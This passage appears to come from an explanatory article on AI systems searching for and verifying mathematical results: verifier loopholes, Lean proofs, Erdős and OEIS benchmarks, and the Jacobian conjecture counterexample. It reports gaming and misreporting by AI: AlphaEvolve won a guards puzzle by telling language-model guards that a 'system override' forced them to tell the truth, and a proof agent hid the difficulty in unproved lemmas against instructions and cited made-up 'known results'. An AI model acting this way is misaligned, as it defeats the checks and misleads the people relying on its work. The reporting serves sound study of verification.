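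Some candidates are valid but useless. Sidorenko's conjecture is an inequality about how often a small network occurs inside a large one, and perfectly uniform networks always give equality. A search for a counterexample could settle on these networks, so the researchers penalised candidates close to uniform. They found no counterexample.

### Stricter checks

Exact arithmetic closes many numerical loopholes, but it is slow. For the uncertainty inequality, Georgiev and colleagues wrote both a fast verifier that used ordinary rounded decimals and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. Interval arithmetic is a compromise in which the program stores a lower and an upper bound for every quantity and accepts a candidate only if the condition holds throughout the interval. If a squared distance must be at least 0.04 and its bounds are 0.0399 and 0.0401, the program rejects the candidate.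 Tao recommends exact or interval arithmetic, with worst-case assumptions wherever a measurement is uncertain.

Another option is to search with a quick check and recheck the best candidates more strictly. The researchers did this for polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, where the aim was to keep the polynomial's largest size on the unit circle small. They measured the size at sample points during the search and later at a finer set. More points alone don't prove a bound, but a theorem can fill the gaps between them. Bernstein's inequality limits how fast a polynomial of degree n can change on the circle to n times its largest size. With M evenly spaced points, the true maximum is therefore at most

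(largest sampled size) / (1 − πn/M).

For degree 100 and 31,416 points, the true maximum can exceed the sampled one by only about 1%.

A nearly correct object can sometimes lead to an exactly correct one. For kissing numbers, Georgiev and colleagues considered a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰ small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists. One such argument involves rounding the centres of the spheres to whole-number coordinates on a very fine scale. If every pair of centres is at least as far apart as the farthest centre is from the origin, the angle between them, seen from the origin, is at least 60 degrees, which is the condition for equal spheres in those directions to touch the central sphere without overlapping. A program can compare these distances using only whole numbers.

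A cautious check can understate how good a construction is, as happened with the moving sofa problem. The problem is to find the largest shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions, and the verifier cut away every part of the shape that left the corridor. Checking only the listed positions could have let the shape pass through a wall between two of them, so the researchers counted only the parts that provably stayed inside throughout. In a three-dimensional version, this gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81 for a shape whose volume they estimate at 1.84. The guaranteed volume is still larger than those of the two earlier candidates, which are about 1.74 and 1.77.

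Verifiers that relied on cheap language models were especially easy to exploit. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that found a $110 prize behind one of three doors by asking three guards yes-or-no questions. Language models played the guards, each with its own rule about when to lie. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the models made mistakes on convoluted questions. AlphaEvolve eventually earned $110 every time by telling the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth.

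### When a formula matches a number

A wrong closed-form formula can match the target number by chance. Suppose a search tries 10¹² formulas whose values are spread evenly over the possible range. About 10⁷ of them will match the first five digits of the target, but the expected number that match twenty digits is 10⁻⁸. HorizonMath's twenty-digit test will therefore almost certainly reject a formula fitted only to the five digits in the prompt. If only ten digits are available, the test uses those, and about 100 of the formulas would pass by chance.

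Hiding digits gives only partial protection. Each problem defines its number, so a model that can run code can often compute further digits itself. A match to twenty digits then says little about a formula with many adjustable parts. Take three fixed constants α, β and γ, and consider

(aα + bβ + cγ) / d,

where a, b, c and d are whole numbers of up to five digits. There are about 10²⁰ such formulas, so one of them will match a typical target to around twenty digits, and standard algorithms can find it without trying them all. A match is convincing when it runs to many more digits than the formula itself contains. GPT-5.4 Pro's formula for the spinor integral has only a few small numbers in it and matches 140 digits.

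Even a very short formula can be wrong. The integral

∫₀^∞ cos(2x) cos(x) cos(x/2) cos(x/3) ⋯ dx

agrees with π/8 to more than 40 digits, yet the two are not equal. A twenty-digit test would accept π/8. This near miss comes from the structure of the integral, so a calculation that assumes evenly spread values gives no warning of it.

Wang and colleagues report that 43 of GPT-5.4 Pro's answers on HorizonMath passed the numerical test, but the benchmark's language-model judge flagged them for forbidden operations. Eight solutions were accepted on the whole benchmark. An answer that integrates numerically, for instance, may produce the right number without explaining it. The judge can also miss subtle loopholes or reject unusual but valid answers. Wang and colleagues call the formulas that pass "high-confidence conjectures until proven".

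A specially written verifier can also fail to recognise correct answers. Epoch AI removed two problems from *FrontierMath* for this reason in July 2026, according to its change log. One asked for a surface with many singularities, which are points where it is not smooth, such as the tip of a cone. A month earlier, Epoch had changed the prompt because the verifier could not yet handle one of the methods the prompt described. The other problem asked for an algorithm that decides whether a single crossing change can untie a given knot. A program can test such an algorithm on only finitely many knots. Epoch adds an AI solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

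### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each step of a proof, avoids these numerical problems. But it certifies the statement as written, which may not be what people meant.

Erdős problem #741 starts from a set A of whole numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density. One part of the problem asks whether A can always be split into two sets so that the pairwise sums within each also have positive density. The density of a set is the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to it, as N grows. This share may not converge. For the numbers with an odd number of digits, it oscillates between about 0.91 and 0.09. Mathematicians therefore distinguish the upper density, here 10/11, from the lower density, here 1/11, and say that a set has an exact density only if the two are equal.

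According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent disproved the exact-density version and proved the upper-density version, while the lower-density version remains open. Both proofs are correct, and the answer to Erdős's question depends on which version he meant. In all, the agent resolved nine formal statements of seven Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved.

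*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open conjectures. Its maintainers have corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics. In 83% of these cases, the original wording was clear and the error arose in translating it into Lean.

Known cases help expose such errors. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which the products of the corresponding entries in any two different rows add up to zero. Suppose a Lean definition includes the condition on rows but forgets to require that the entries be 1 or −1. A table of zeros then qualifies at every size, and the Hadamard conjecture has a one-line proof. But the same definition also allows a Hadamard matrix of order 3, which is known to be impossible, so a simple test would reveal the mistake. The collection includes 2,144 test statements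 of various kinds. It also lists solved cases of conjectures next to the open ones, and a disproof of a solved case would show that the definition is wrong.

The maintainers also regularly run automated provers on the whole collection. When they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements, so an unexpectedly easy proof of an open conjecture is a reason to reread the statement.

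Sometimes the original question is at fault. Erdős problem #978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k with whole-number coefficients that does not factor into smaller ones. It asks whether infinitely many of the values f(n) avoid being divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. For k = 5, that means divisibility by a cube. Consider

f(n) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) + 8.

This polynomial does not factor, but the product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 8, so every value of f is divisible by 2³. The answer to the question as literally stated is therefore trivially no. After several attempts to formalise the question, mathematicians added other hypotheses and the condition that no prime may cause this kind of obstruction.

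A submitted proof may also establish something other than the agreed statement. Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against this by comparing the untrusted submission with a trusted copy of the statement. It accepts the submission only if the proof establishes exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also has the kernel recheck the whole proof in an isolated environment.

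Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator itself and the isolation, as well as the statement, which Comparator takes as given. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator in their benchmark of 68 conjectures. They took 50 statements from *Formal Conjectures* and generated the other 18 automatically, and Bloom reviewed each of the 18 against the original problem.

### Importance, novelty and origin

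A correct answer to a faithfully stated problem may still be unimportant. In March 2026 Epoch AI dropped a problem that an AI had solved, after deciding that no solution would be publishable on its own.

Solving an open problem does not necessarily require a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. Others, including the unit distance conjecture, had been studied in numerous papers. Lean accepts a correct proof whether or not it contains a new idea, and it can take experts a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, had thirty expert referees assess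 39 submissions for correctness, novelty, exposition and accurate citations.

Epoch relies heavily on reports from the people involved to decide who solved a problem. It has provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix of order 668, which has passed its check, but will revise that credit if the team reports that people contributed significantly to the core mathematical ideas.

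## Formal proofs as the thing that is checked

In generate-and-verify search with Lean, a model writes a candidate proof and Lean's kernel checks it. The search can be applied to any statement that Lean can express, including general statements that no single packing or matrix could settle.

If a conjecture is false, the model can prove its negation instead, as Adamczewski points out, whereas a search for an object that doesn't exist can only fail. The same kernel also checks every proof, so nobody has to write a new verifier for each problem.

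### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof is usually a series of commands called tactics. Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements still to prove, along with the assumptions available for each. A tactic closes a goal or replaces it with others. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

An example is the statement that 0 + n = n for every whole number n. Lean defines addition by two rules: m + 0 = m, and m + (k + 1) = (m + k) + 1. Neither rule gives the statement directly, because the 0 is on the left. The induction tactic replaces the goal with two new ones. The first, 0 + 0 = 0, follows from the first rule. The second is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, with the assumption that 0 + k = k. The second rule turns its left side into (0 + k) + 1, and the assumption turns that into k + 1.

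Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, but those bugs don't make the check unsound. Jiang, Liang and colleagues explain in *From Solvers to Research* (2026) that a tactic only builds a proof in the kernel's basic language, and the kernel then checks that proof. The special tactic "sorry" closes any goal without proving it, so a person or a model can test an outline before filling in the details. A finished proof can't contain it.

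### Listing every proof

A computer could in principle write out every possible text in order of length and have the kernel check each one. If a statement has a proof, this procedure eventually finds it. If the computer also looks for disproofs, it settles every statement that Lean's axioms can prove or refute. It runs forever on any other statement, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that such statements exist if the axioms are consistent.

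We can't infer how hard a proof is to find from the fact that a computer can check it. A program that listed every possible formal proof and checked each one would eventually find a proof of 0 + n = n, and it would eventually find a proof of the hardest theorem ever proved as well.

If there are 100 tactics to choose from at each step and the proof takes 20 steps, there are 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible sequences. A computer testing a billion per second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to try them all. In the terms used earlier for repeated sampling, picking out one sequence takes about 133 bits. A billion samples supply only about 30 of those bits, so the generator has to supply the other 100 or so.

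The true numbers vary. A theorem may have many proofs, which makes the search easier, but a tactic can refer to any theorem in Lean's library, so 100 choices per step is a low estimate. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't apply, which rules out every sequence that continues from it. However, it doesn't flag a tactic that applies but doesn't lead to a proof.

Good guesses shrink the search. If a model picks the right tactic half the time, about one attempt in a million gets all 20 steps right. Splitting the proof into lemmas, or intermediate results, also helps. If four lemmas take five steps each, and the search can work on each separately, there are only 4 × 10¹⁰ sequences to try, which would take the computer 40 seconds. But the search first needs four true lemmas that together imply the theorem, and finding them may be much of the original difficulty.

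Researchers have worked on guiding proof search since Newell and Simon's Logic Theory Machine of 1956. AlphaProof, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it, builds a tree in which each node is a list of goals and each branch is a tactic. A neural network, trained first on human-written proofs, guides the choice of branches. When a tactic leaves several goals, the search first tries the one that looks hardest, because the proof must establish all of them. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) cautions that such a search can't succeed unless the model proposes good steps.

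### The agent loop

General language models now do this work by writing and repairing whole Lean files. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, built a basic agent around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a Lean file that states the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. It thinks about a strategy in ordinary language and edits the file.
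3. Lean compiles the file and returns any error messages.
4. The model repairs the errors, or splits a difficult goal into lemmas, and compiles again.
5. If the session ends with a "sorry" still in the file, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and a new session starts from that file.

When no "sorry" remains, a separate program similar to Comparator confirms that the agent has proved the original statement.

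The researchers also built a fuller version, which can send individual goals to AlphaProof and keeps a shared collection of unfinished proofs, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Unlike those programs, an unfinished proof has no natural score, so a cheaper model ranks the proofs, seven at a time, by how plausible, clear and original they look. These rankings only guide the search, so a bad one can waste effort but can't get a false proof accepted.

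*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the loop can add. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 128 independent attempts at a Lean proof for each of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, and solved none. The LEAP agent, which uses the same model, solved all 12. On 30 hard olympiad-style problems, the model solved 3.3% with 128 independent attempts, and the agent solved 56.7%. An agent run involves many calls to the model, so part of the gain may come from extra computing.

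LEAP stores its goals in a graph. It first tries to prove a goal directly. If that fails, it proposes plans, each a set of lemmas, and has Lean confirm that the lemmas would imply the goal. The goal is solved once LEAP has proved every lemma in any one plan, and different plans can share lemmas. A language model reviews each plan and rejects lemmas that are no easier than the goal. Lean can't detect this problem, because a plan that merely restates the goal is logically valid.

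### Nine Erdős statements

In February 2026, *Formal Conjectures* contained Lean versions of 353 open Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their full agent on all of them, and it resolved nine (2.5%). They put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, but this leaves out the cost of finding out which problems the agent could solve. If each of the 344 failures had cost only $100, they would have added about $3,800 to the cost of each success.

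The researchers then compared several versions of the agent on the nine solved statements. The basic agent solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder ones, #125 and #138, but about twice as expensive on most of the others. The test included only problems the full agent had solved, so it doesn't show whether the basic agent would have solved others that the full agent missed. LEAP later solved all nine as well.

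Neither AlphaProof on its own nor the basic agent with two smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. The smaller models ran in the same loop with the same access to Lean's error messages, so their failure is good evidence that the quality of the proposals was decisive.

Adamczewski and Bloom count these nine statements as only four clearly resolved problems. Two of the nine are variants of a problem's main question, and one of those variants was never posed by Erdős.

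Problem #12 illustrates such a solution. In 1970 Erdős and András Sárközy asked how dense an infinite set of positive integers can be if no member divides the sum of two different larger members. One part of the problem is whether there is such a set that, for some constant c > 0, contains at least c√N of the numbers up to N for every large enough N.

The agent built a set out of widely separated blocks and gave each block its own odd prime. Every number in a block is a multiple of the block's prime, and every number in a later block leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by that prime. Suppose a, b and c are in the set and a divides b + c, where b and c are larger than a and at least one of them is in a later block. Then b + c must be a multiple of the prime for a's block. But dividing b + c by that prime leaves a remainder of 0 + 1 or 1 + 1, and an odd prime divides neither 1 nor 2, so a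 cannot divide b + c.

That leaves the case where all three numbers are in the same block. Each block runs from some number P to at most 1.1P. Since b and c are both larger than a, b + c is more than 2a. It is also at most 2.2P, which is less than 3a, so a can't divide it. The agent's proof also makes sure that no three numbers in a block are evenly spaced, to rule out b + c = 2a. This is unnecessary because b + c is already more than 2a. The kernel checks only that a proof is correct, so it doesn't detect unnecessary steps.

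The agent also solved a second part of #12, which asks about much denser sets. The answer to this part implies the answer to the first. Several mathematicians had published partial results on these questions. But after Tsoukalas and colleagues released the proofs, someone noticed that a small change to the construction in the 1970 paper would have answered both. A third part of the problem is still open.

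Problem #125 concerns the sums formed by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to a number that uses only 0 and 1 in base 4. The agent proved that, for any positive share, however small, there are arbitrarily large N for which these sums make up less than that share of the numbers up to N. Counting alone doesn't rule out that the sums cover a fixed share of all numbers, because up to N there are roughly N^0.63 numbers of the first kind and N^0.5 of the second, which makes about N^1.13 pairs. In one recorded attempt, AlphaProof proved every goal but one. The model split that goal into three lemmas, and AlphaProof then proved those too.

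On the problems it failed to solve, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into a single lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and marked it "sorry". It kept doing this even when instructed not to. In other cases it relied on unproved lemmas that it described as known results, but the researchers found it had made them up. A reader might have missed the same gaps in an informal proof.

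### OEIS Open

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested the full agent on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A Gemini model had chosen them as interesting but not famous and translated them into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the Lean definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. It proved 44 of the conjectures (9%).

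In August 2026 Adamczewski released the same 492 conjectures as a benchmark, OEIS Open. The agent was a simple loop that let a model run commands, edit files and see its remaining budget. With at most $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random sample of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200 each, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44%.

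Some of the resolved conjectures needed a general proof. One is that, for every n, dividing each of the squares 1², 2², …, n² by n leaves remainders that add up to at most (n² − 1)/2. The proof uses advanced tools from number theory.

Other conjectures turned out to be false. One came from Zhi-Wei Sun, who proposed 37% of the conjectures in the benchmark. It concerns the smallest k for which the first k of the numbers 2¹ − 1, 2² − 2, 2³ − 3 and so on give every possible remainder when divided by n. Sun conjectured that k is always less than 2(p − 1), where p is the nth prime. For n = 3, k is 4 and the limit is 8. A Claude model proved that the conjecture fails at n = 550,172, where k is at least 17,135,927 and the limit is at most 17,135,926.

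The simple loop resolved more than three times as many conjectures as Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent, but it used models released two to three months later. Tsoukalas and colleagues had also reviewed each of their 44 results for translation errors, while Adamczewski did not review the new ones. Comparisons within the benchmark are more reliable because they use the same models. A more elaborate agent, or access to 476,000 mathematics papers, made no difference to how many conjectures those models resolved.

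Successful attempts cost between $6 and $10 on average, depending on the model. If all of Claude Opus 4.8's failed attempts used their full $50, the total cost was about $127 per resolved conjecture. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures resolved by about ten percentage points.

Most of these conjectures have probably had little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that models can prove new statements without help than that they can prove statements experts have tried and failed to prove.

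### Refining an existing proof

Lean can also check small improvements to a known proof. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, illustrate the idea with Archimedes' method for approximating π. Let Pₙ be half the perimeter of a regular polygon with 2ⁿ⁺² sides inside a circle of radius 1. If sin x > x − x³/c for positive x, then using π < 4 gives

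π − Pₙ < (4/c) / 4ⁿ.

Replacing c = 4 with the sharper c = 6 lowers the factor 4/c from 1 to 2/3, and the rest of the proof stays the same.

They applied this approach to Korenblum's constant, which concerns functions f and g that have convergent power series on the disk of radius 1. Suppose |f| ≤ |g| at every point farther than c from the centre. If c is small enough, the integral of |f|² over the whole disk can't exceed that of |g|². Korenblum's constant is the largest c for which this always holds. Published proofs placed it between 0.3554 and about 0.678.

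As a baseline, the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve, the evolutionary system described earlier, on the lower bound. It evaluated 103 programs, of which 15 failed the check and 88 passed but left the bound unchanged at 0.3554. The model made only cosmetic edits, none of which changed the structure of the proof.

Their own framework raised the bound to 0.356565 over about four days. One agent looks for a loose estimate and writes a plan to tighten it, a second edits the Lean proof, and a third checks the result. Li and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of several versions, starting from a bound the framework had reached partway through:

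| Version | Best lower bound |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.35646 |
| Full framework | 0.35658 |
| One model without tools, given the results of each check | 0.35648 |
| Independent attempts without feedback | no improvement |
| Full framework without the prepared Lean proof | no improvement |

In the last case, the agents wrote 5,646 lines of valid Lean trying to rebuild the missing proof. Each version had only one run. ShinkaEvolve was not part of this comparison. It started from the published bound and used an older model without tools, so we can't attribute its failure to evolutionary search alone.

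Frank Wikström has since raised the bound to 0.4263 by a different method, an increase about 60 times as large as the framework's. A proof's overall argument limits how much tightening its estimates can improve the result, just as the formulation limits a search over packings or functions.

The same work shows what can go wrong when Lean checks only part of an argument. Lean is slow at heavy numerical work, so the framework computed the numerical bounds in a separate program and gave them to Lean as axioms. In a second case study, on Grothendieck's constant, the framework appeared to have lowered a key quantity to 1/268,000. It then found that its numerical checks had cut off an infinite series without bounding the remainder. After repairs, the best value it could certify was 2/7, which still improved the bound on Grothendieck's constant by 10⁻¹⁷.

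### What working in Lean costs

A model can attempt a conjecture only if someone can state it in Lean, which requires Lean definitions of everything the conjecture mentions. Mathlib, Lean's main library, covers some fields much better than others. *Formal Conjectures* keeps 251 files of definitions and lemmas that its statements need but Mathlib lacks. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that they succeeded mostly in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where the library is well developed. The 353 Erdős problems they tried were fewer than a third of those in Bloom's catalogue, and probably among the easiest to state in Lean.

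Writing a proof in Lean is also a separate skill from finding one. When Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct proof in ordinary language to translate into Lean, it solved no more problems in 128 attempts than it had without the proof. A model can therefore fail in Lean even when it has a correct mathematical argument. Agents have since become much better at writing Lean, and AI systems have produced Lean proofs of far more famous results.

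People still do much of the preparation. Before the framework started on Grothendieck's constant, Li and colleagues had written the existing proof in about 15,000 lines of Lean. In the project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, the mathematician Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems and validated solutions, according to Aarhus University.

A test that accepts only proofs or disproofs also gives no credit for some valuable results. Adamczewski gives the example of showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians would often treat that as a sufficient answer for now, but it counts as a failure on OEIS Open.

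## A counterexample that is easy to check and hard to find

An easy check makes a search possible but doesn't make it short. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is an example. A single counterexample would refute it, but nobody found one for 87 years. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted one on X, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the announcement as very casual. Anyone can check the counterexample with pencil and paper.

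### What the conjecture claimed

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, computing each output with a polynomial. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) adds the square of the second number to the first. Subtracting that square undoes it, so the inverse (u, v) → (u − v², v) is also a polynomial map. Other maps have no inverse because they send different points to the same point. For example, x → x² sends both 2 and −2 to 4.

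Calculus has a test for whether a map can be undone near a given point. A map with three inputs and three outputs has nine rates of change, one for each pairing of an output with an input. The determinant of the 3 by 3 table of these rates is called the Jacobian determinant. If it isn't zero at a point, the map sends different points near it to different places.

The conjecture concerns maps that pass this test at every point, including points with complex coordinates. A polynomial that is never zero on the complex numbers must be constant, so these are the maps whose determinant is a nonzero constant. The conjecture was that every such map has a polynomial inverse, meaning that a map that can be undone near every point can be undone as a whole.

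The Jacobian conjecture is easy to prove for one variable, because a polynomial with a constant, nonzero derivative is a straight line. For two variables it is still open. In any number of variables, a polynomial map with a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant that sends two different points to the same point is a counterexample.

### Checking the map

The counterexample has three variables, and Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes its three outputs in essentially this form:

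F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the first point, x and y are zero, so the only term left is z in F₁. At the second, xy = −3/2, which makes both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal to −1/2. The outputs are then

F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

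F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The third point differs from the second only in the signs of x and y. Flipping both signs leaves F₁ unchanged and flips the signs of F₂ and F₃, which are zero here anyway.

The determinant takes a little more work. One can multiply everything out, but it is shorter to split the map into two steps. Wherever x is not zero, let k = 1/x, r = y + 1/x and s = F₃. Substituting these into the formulas gives

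F₁ = kr + r² − sr³, F₂ = 2k + 4r − 3sr², F₃ = s.

The first step goes from (x, y, z) to (k, r, s). Since k depends only on x, and r only on x and y, the determinant of this step is the product of three rates: −1/x² for k with x, 1 for r with y, and −x³ for s with z. That product is x. The second step goes from (k, r, s) to the outputs and leaves s alone, so its determinant involves only k and r:

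r(4 − 6sr) − 2(k + 2r − 3sr²) = −2k = −2/x.

The determinants of successive steps multiply, so the whole map has determinant x × (−2/x) = −2 wherever x is not zero. The determinant is a polynomial, so it must also equal −2 where x = 0.

These calculations use exact fractions, so a search has no rounding or tolerance to exploit. Proof checkers confirmed the result almost at once. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke the next morning to find the counterexample already checked in Lean. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks it independently in Isabelle, another proof language, and proves that adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every dimension from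 three up.

### How large a blind search would be

The largest of the three polynomials has degree seven. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three of them has 360. The determinant can have degree as high as 18, which allows 1,330 coefficients, and 1,329 of them must be zero for it to be constant. Tao concludes from this mismatch between 360 coefficients and 1,329 conditions that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map.

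The coefficients in the counterexample are whole numbers between −12 and 12. Restricting a search to that range still leaves 25³⁶⁰, or about 10⁵⁰³, possible maps. Only 16 of the 360 coefficients are nonzero, but someone searching blindly would not know which 16.

Although the equations outnumber the unknowns, the map (x + y⁷, y, z) satisfies all 1,329 of them, and so do infinitely many others like it. These maps have polynomial inverses, so they are useless as counterexamples. A search that scored maps only by how few unwanted terms their determinants contain would probably end at one of these invertible maps, since they are easy to find and score perfectly. The score would also have to reward maps that send distinct points to the same point.

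The size of the search also depends heavily on how the problem is formulated. The counterexample has a symmetry. Dividing x by a number t, and multiplying y by t and z by t², multiplies F₁ by t², F₂ by t, and F₃ by 1/t. Among maps of degree at most seven with this symmetry, only 26 of the 360 coefficients can be nonzero, and the determinant has at most 36 unwanted terms. Solving 36 equations in 26 unknowns may well be feasible with ordinary algebra software. Tao's count therefore rules out a search through general maps of degree seven, but not a search through a well-chosen family of them.

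### The structure behind the map

Tao went on to explain the example in the same post on his blog, What's new. His explanation starts from the multiplication of two simple polynomials, a linear one and a quadratic one:

L = aZ + bW, Q = cZ² + dZW + eW².

Their product is a cubic with coefficients ac, ad + bc, ae + bd and be. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can be L, with the product of the other two as Q. Multiplication therefore sends three quite different pairs (L, Q) to the same cubic, and a counterexample requires collisions of this kind.

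A pair has five coefficients and a cubic only four. The extra freedom comes from scaling, since doubling L and halving Q leaves the product the same. Tao removes it by requiring that the resultant of L and Q equal 1:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1.

The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, so this condition also rules out a shared root. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root came from L. The map from pairs to cubics is therefore invertible near every point, although it is three-to-one overall.

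The conjecture is about maps from ordinary space, but the pairs that satisfy this condition form a curved four-dimensional set that isn't equivalent to ordinary space. Tao therefore keeps only the pairs whose product has second coefficient ad + bc = 1. This slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, because three freely chosen numbers determine a, b, c, d and e through polynomials, and polynomials also recover the three numbers. Written in terms of those numbers, the other three coefficients of the cubic are Alpöge's map, up to trivial changes of variable.

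Seen this way, the 1,329 cancellations have a single cause. A map that can be undone near every point has a determinant that is never zero, and a polynomial that is never zero is constant, so all the unwanted coefficients vanish. It is still surprising that the slice is ordinary space. Up to symmetry, three kinds of slice avoid the zero cubic, and only one of them works. Tao checked this one by calculation and wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

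The cubic can also be seen in the formulas used to check the determinant. Eliminating k from them leaves

F₃r³ − 2r² + F₂r − 2F₁ = 0.

Solving this equation for r gives the inputs that lead to a given output. For each root, k is half the slope of the cubic there, and x, y and z follow. For the output (0, 4, −2), the equation is −2r³ − 2r² + 4r = 0. Its roots 0, 1 and −2 give the inputs (1/2, −2, 36), (−1/3, 4, 0) and (−1/6, 4, −288). As two roots approach each other, the slope at each approaches zero and x = 1/k grows without bound. Two inputs with the same output therefore can't merge at a finite point, which is why the map is invertible near every point even though different inputs can share an output.

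Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits David Speyer with a more visual description from 23 July. With F₃ fixed, r determines a point on a curve in the plane, and k determines a position along the tangent line at that point. A typical point of the plane lies on three of these tangents, so three inputs map to it. Gao generalised the idea to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two, including some in which arbitrarily many inputs share a typical output.

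These explanations all came after the announcement. Tao published his two days later, working from the finished map, to make the map easier to understand. The explanations show that a short conceptual argument can lead to the map, but not that Fable found it that way.

### What is known about the discovery

Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with suggesting the question, and Fable with work leading to the map. Alpöge published no transcript with the announcement and did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment. The prompt, the number of attempts and any programs Fable ran therefore remain unknown, as does the amount of guidance from Alpöge, who had spent a decade working on computational problems in mathematics.

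Mathew told Roytburg that one can check the example is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Several people have since tried to tell one.

### Patient search through a simple family

van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, shows how little mathematics is needed. Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to see how a person could have found the example without AI. He began with the polynomial

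x + x²y + x³z = x(1 + xy + x²z).

No output of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two lower-degree polynomials. A polynomial map with an output that factors this way and a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant is therefore a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and there is no need to look for two points that the map sends to the same point.

He then assumed that the other two outputs contain z only to the first power. The determinant is then at most quadratic in z, so he could work in three stages, on the terms in z², the terms in z and the terms without z. At each stage he made the simplest choice that removed the unwanted terms. After the first two stages only three numbers remained unknown, and the last stage fixed them. The result was Alpöge's map with its variables and outputs rescaled.

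This makes it plausible that Fable tried simple families of maps one after another, including some that experts had passed over because they expected nothing from them. Van den Essen had at first assumed it was too much to hope that an even simpler polynomial, x + x²y, could be extended to a counterexample in three variables, but it can be.

But he chose his starting point after a former student, Stefan Maubach, remarked on the third output of Alpöge's map, which factors in the same way. Someone without the answer would have had other polynomials to try, and other equally simple-looking choices at every stage. A derivation written afterwards leaves out the dead ends, so we can't infer from it how long an unaided search would have taken.

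### Adapting earlier work

Another suggestion is that Fable modified an example from its training data. In 1999 the Russian mathematician Anatoli Vitushkin described maps of the plane that have a constant determinant but no inverse. They did not refute the conjecture, because their formulas involve division. One of them is undefined along a line and two-to-one almost everywhere else.

On the forum Hacker News, j2kun quoted a claim that the "seed" of the new map was "almost certainly" Vitushkin's example. The claim came from a conversation with Claude that another user had shared. Claude had the finished map but no record of the original session, so its interpretation is no better evidence than any other informed reader's.

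Vitushkin's map does resemble the new one. It is two-to-one because a quadratic has two roots, and the new map is three-to-one because a cubic has three. But a theorem that Andrew Campbell proved in 1973 implies that no polynomial counterexample can be two-to-one, so no repair of Vitushkin's map could have worked while keeping it two-to-one. Even if Fable started from that map, that would not explain how someone, or the model, moved from two-to-one to three-to-one and also removed the division.

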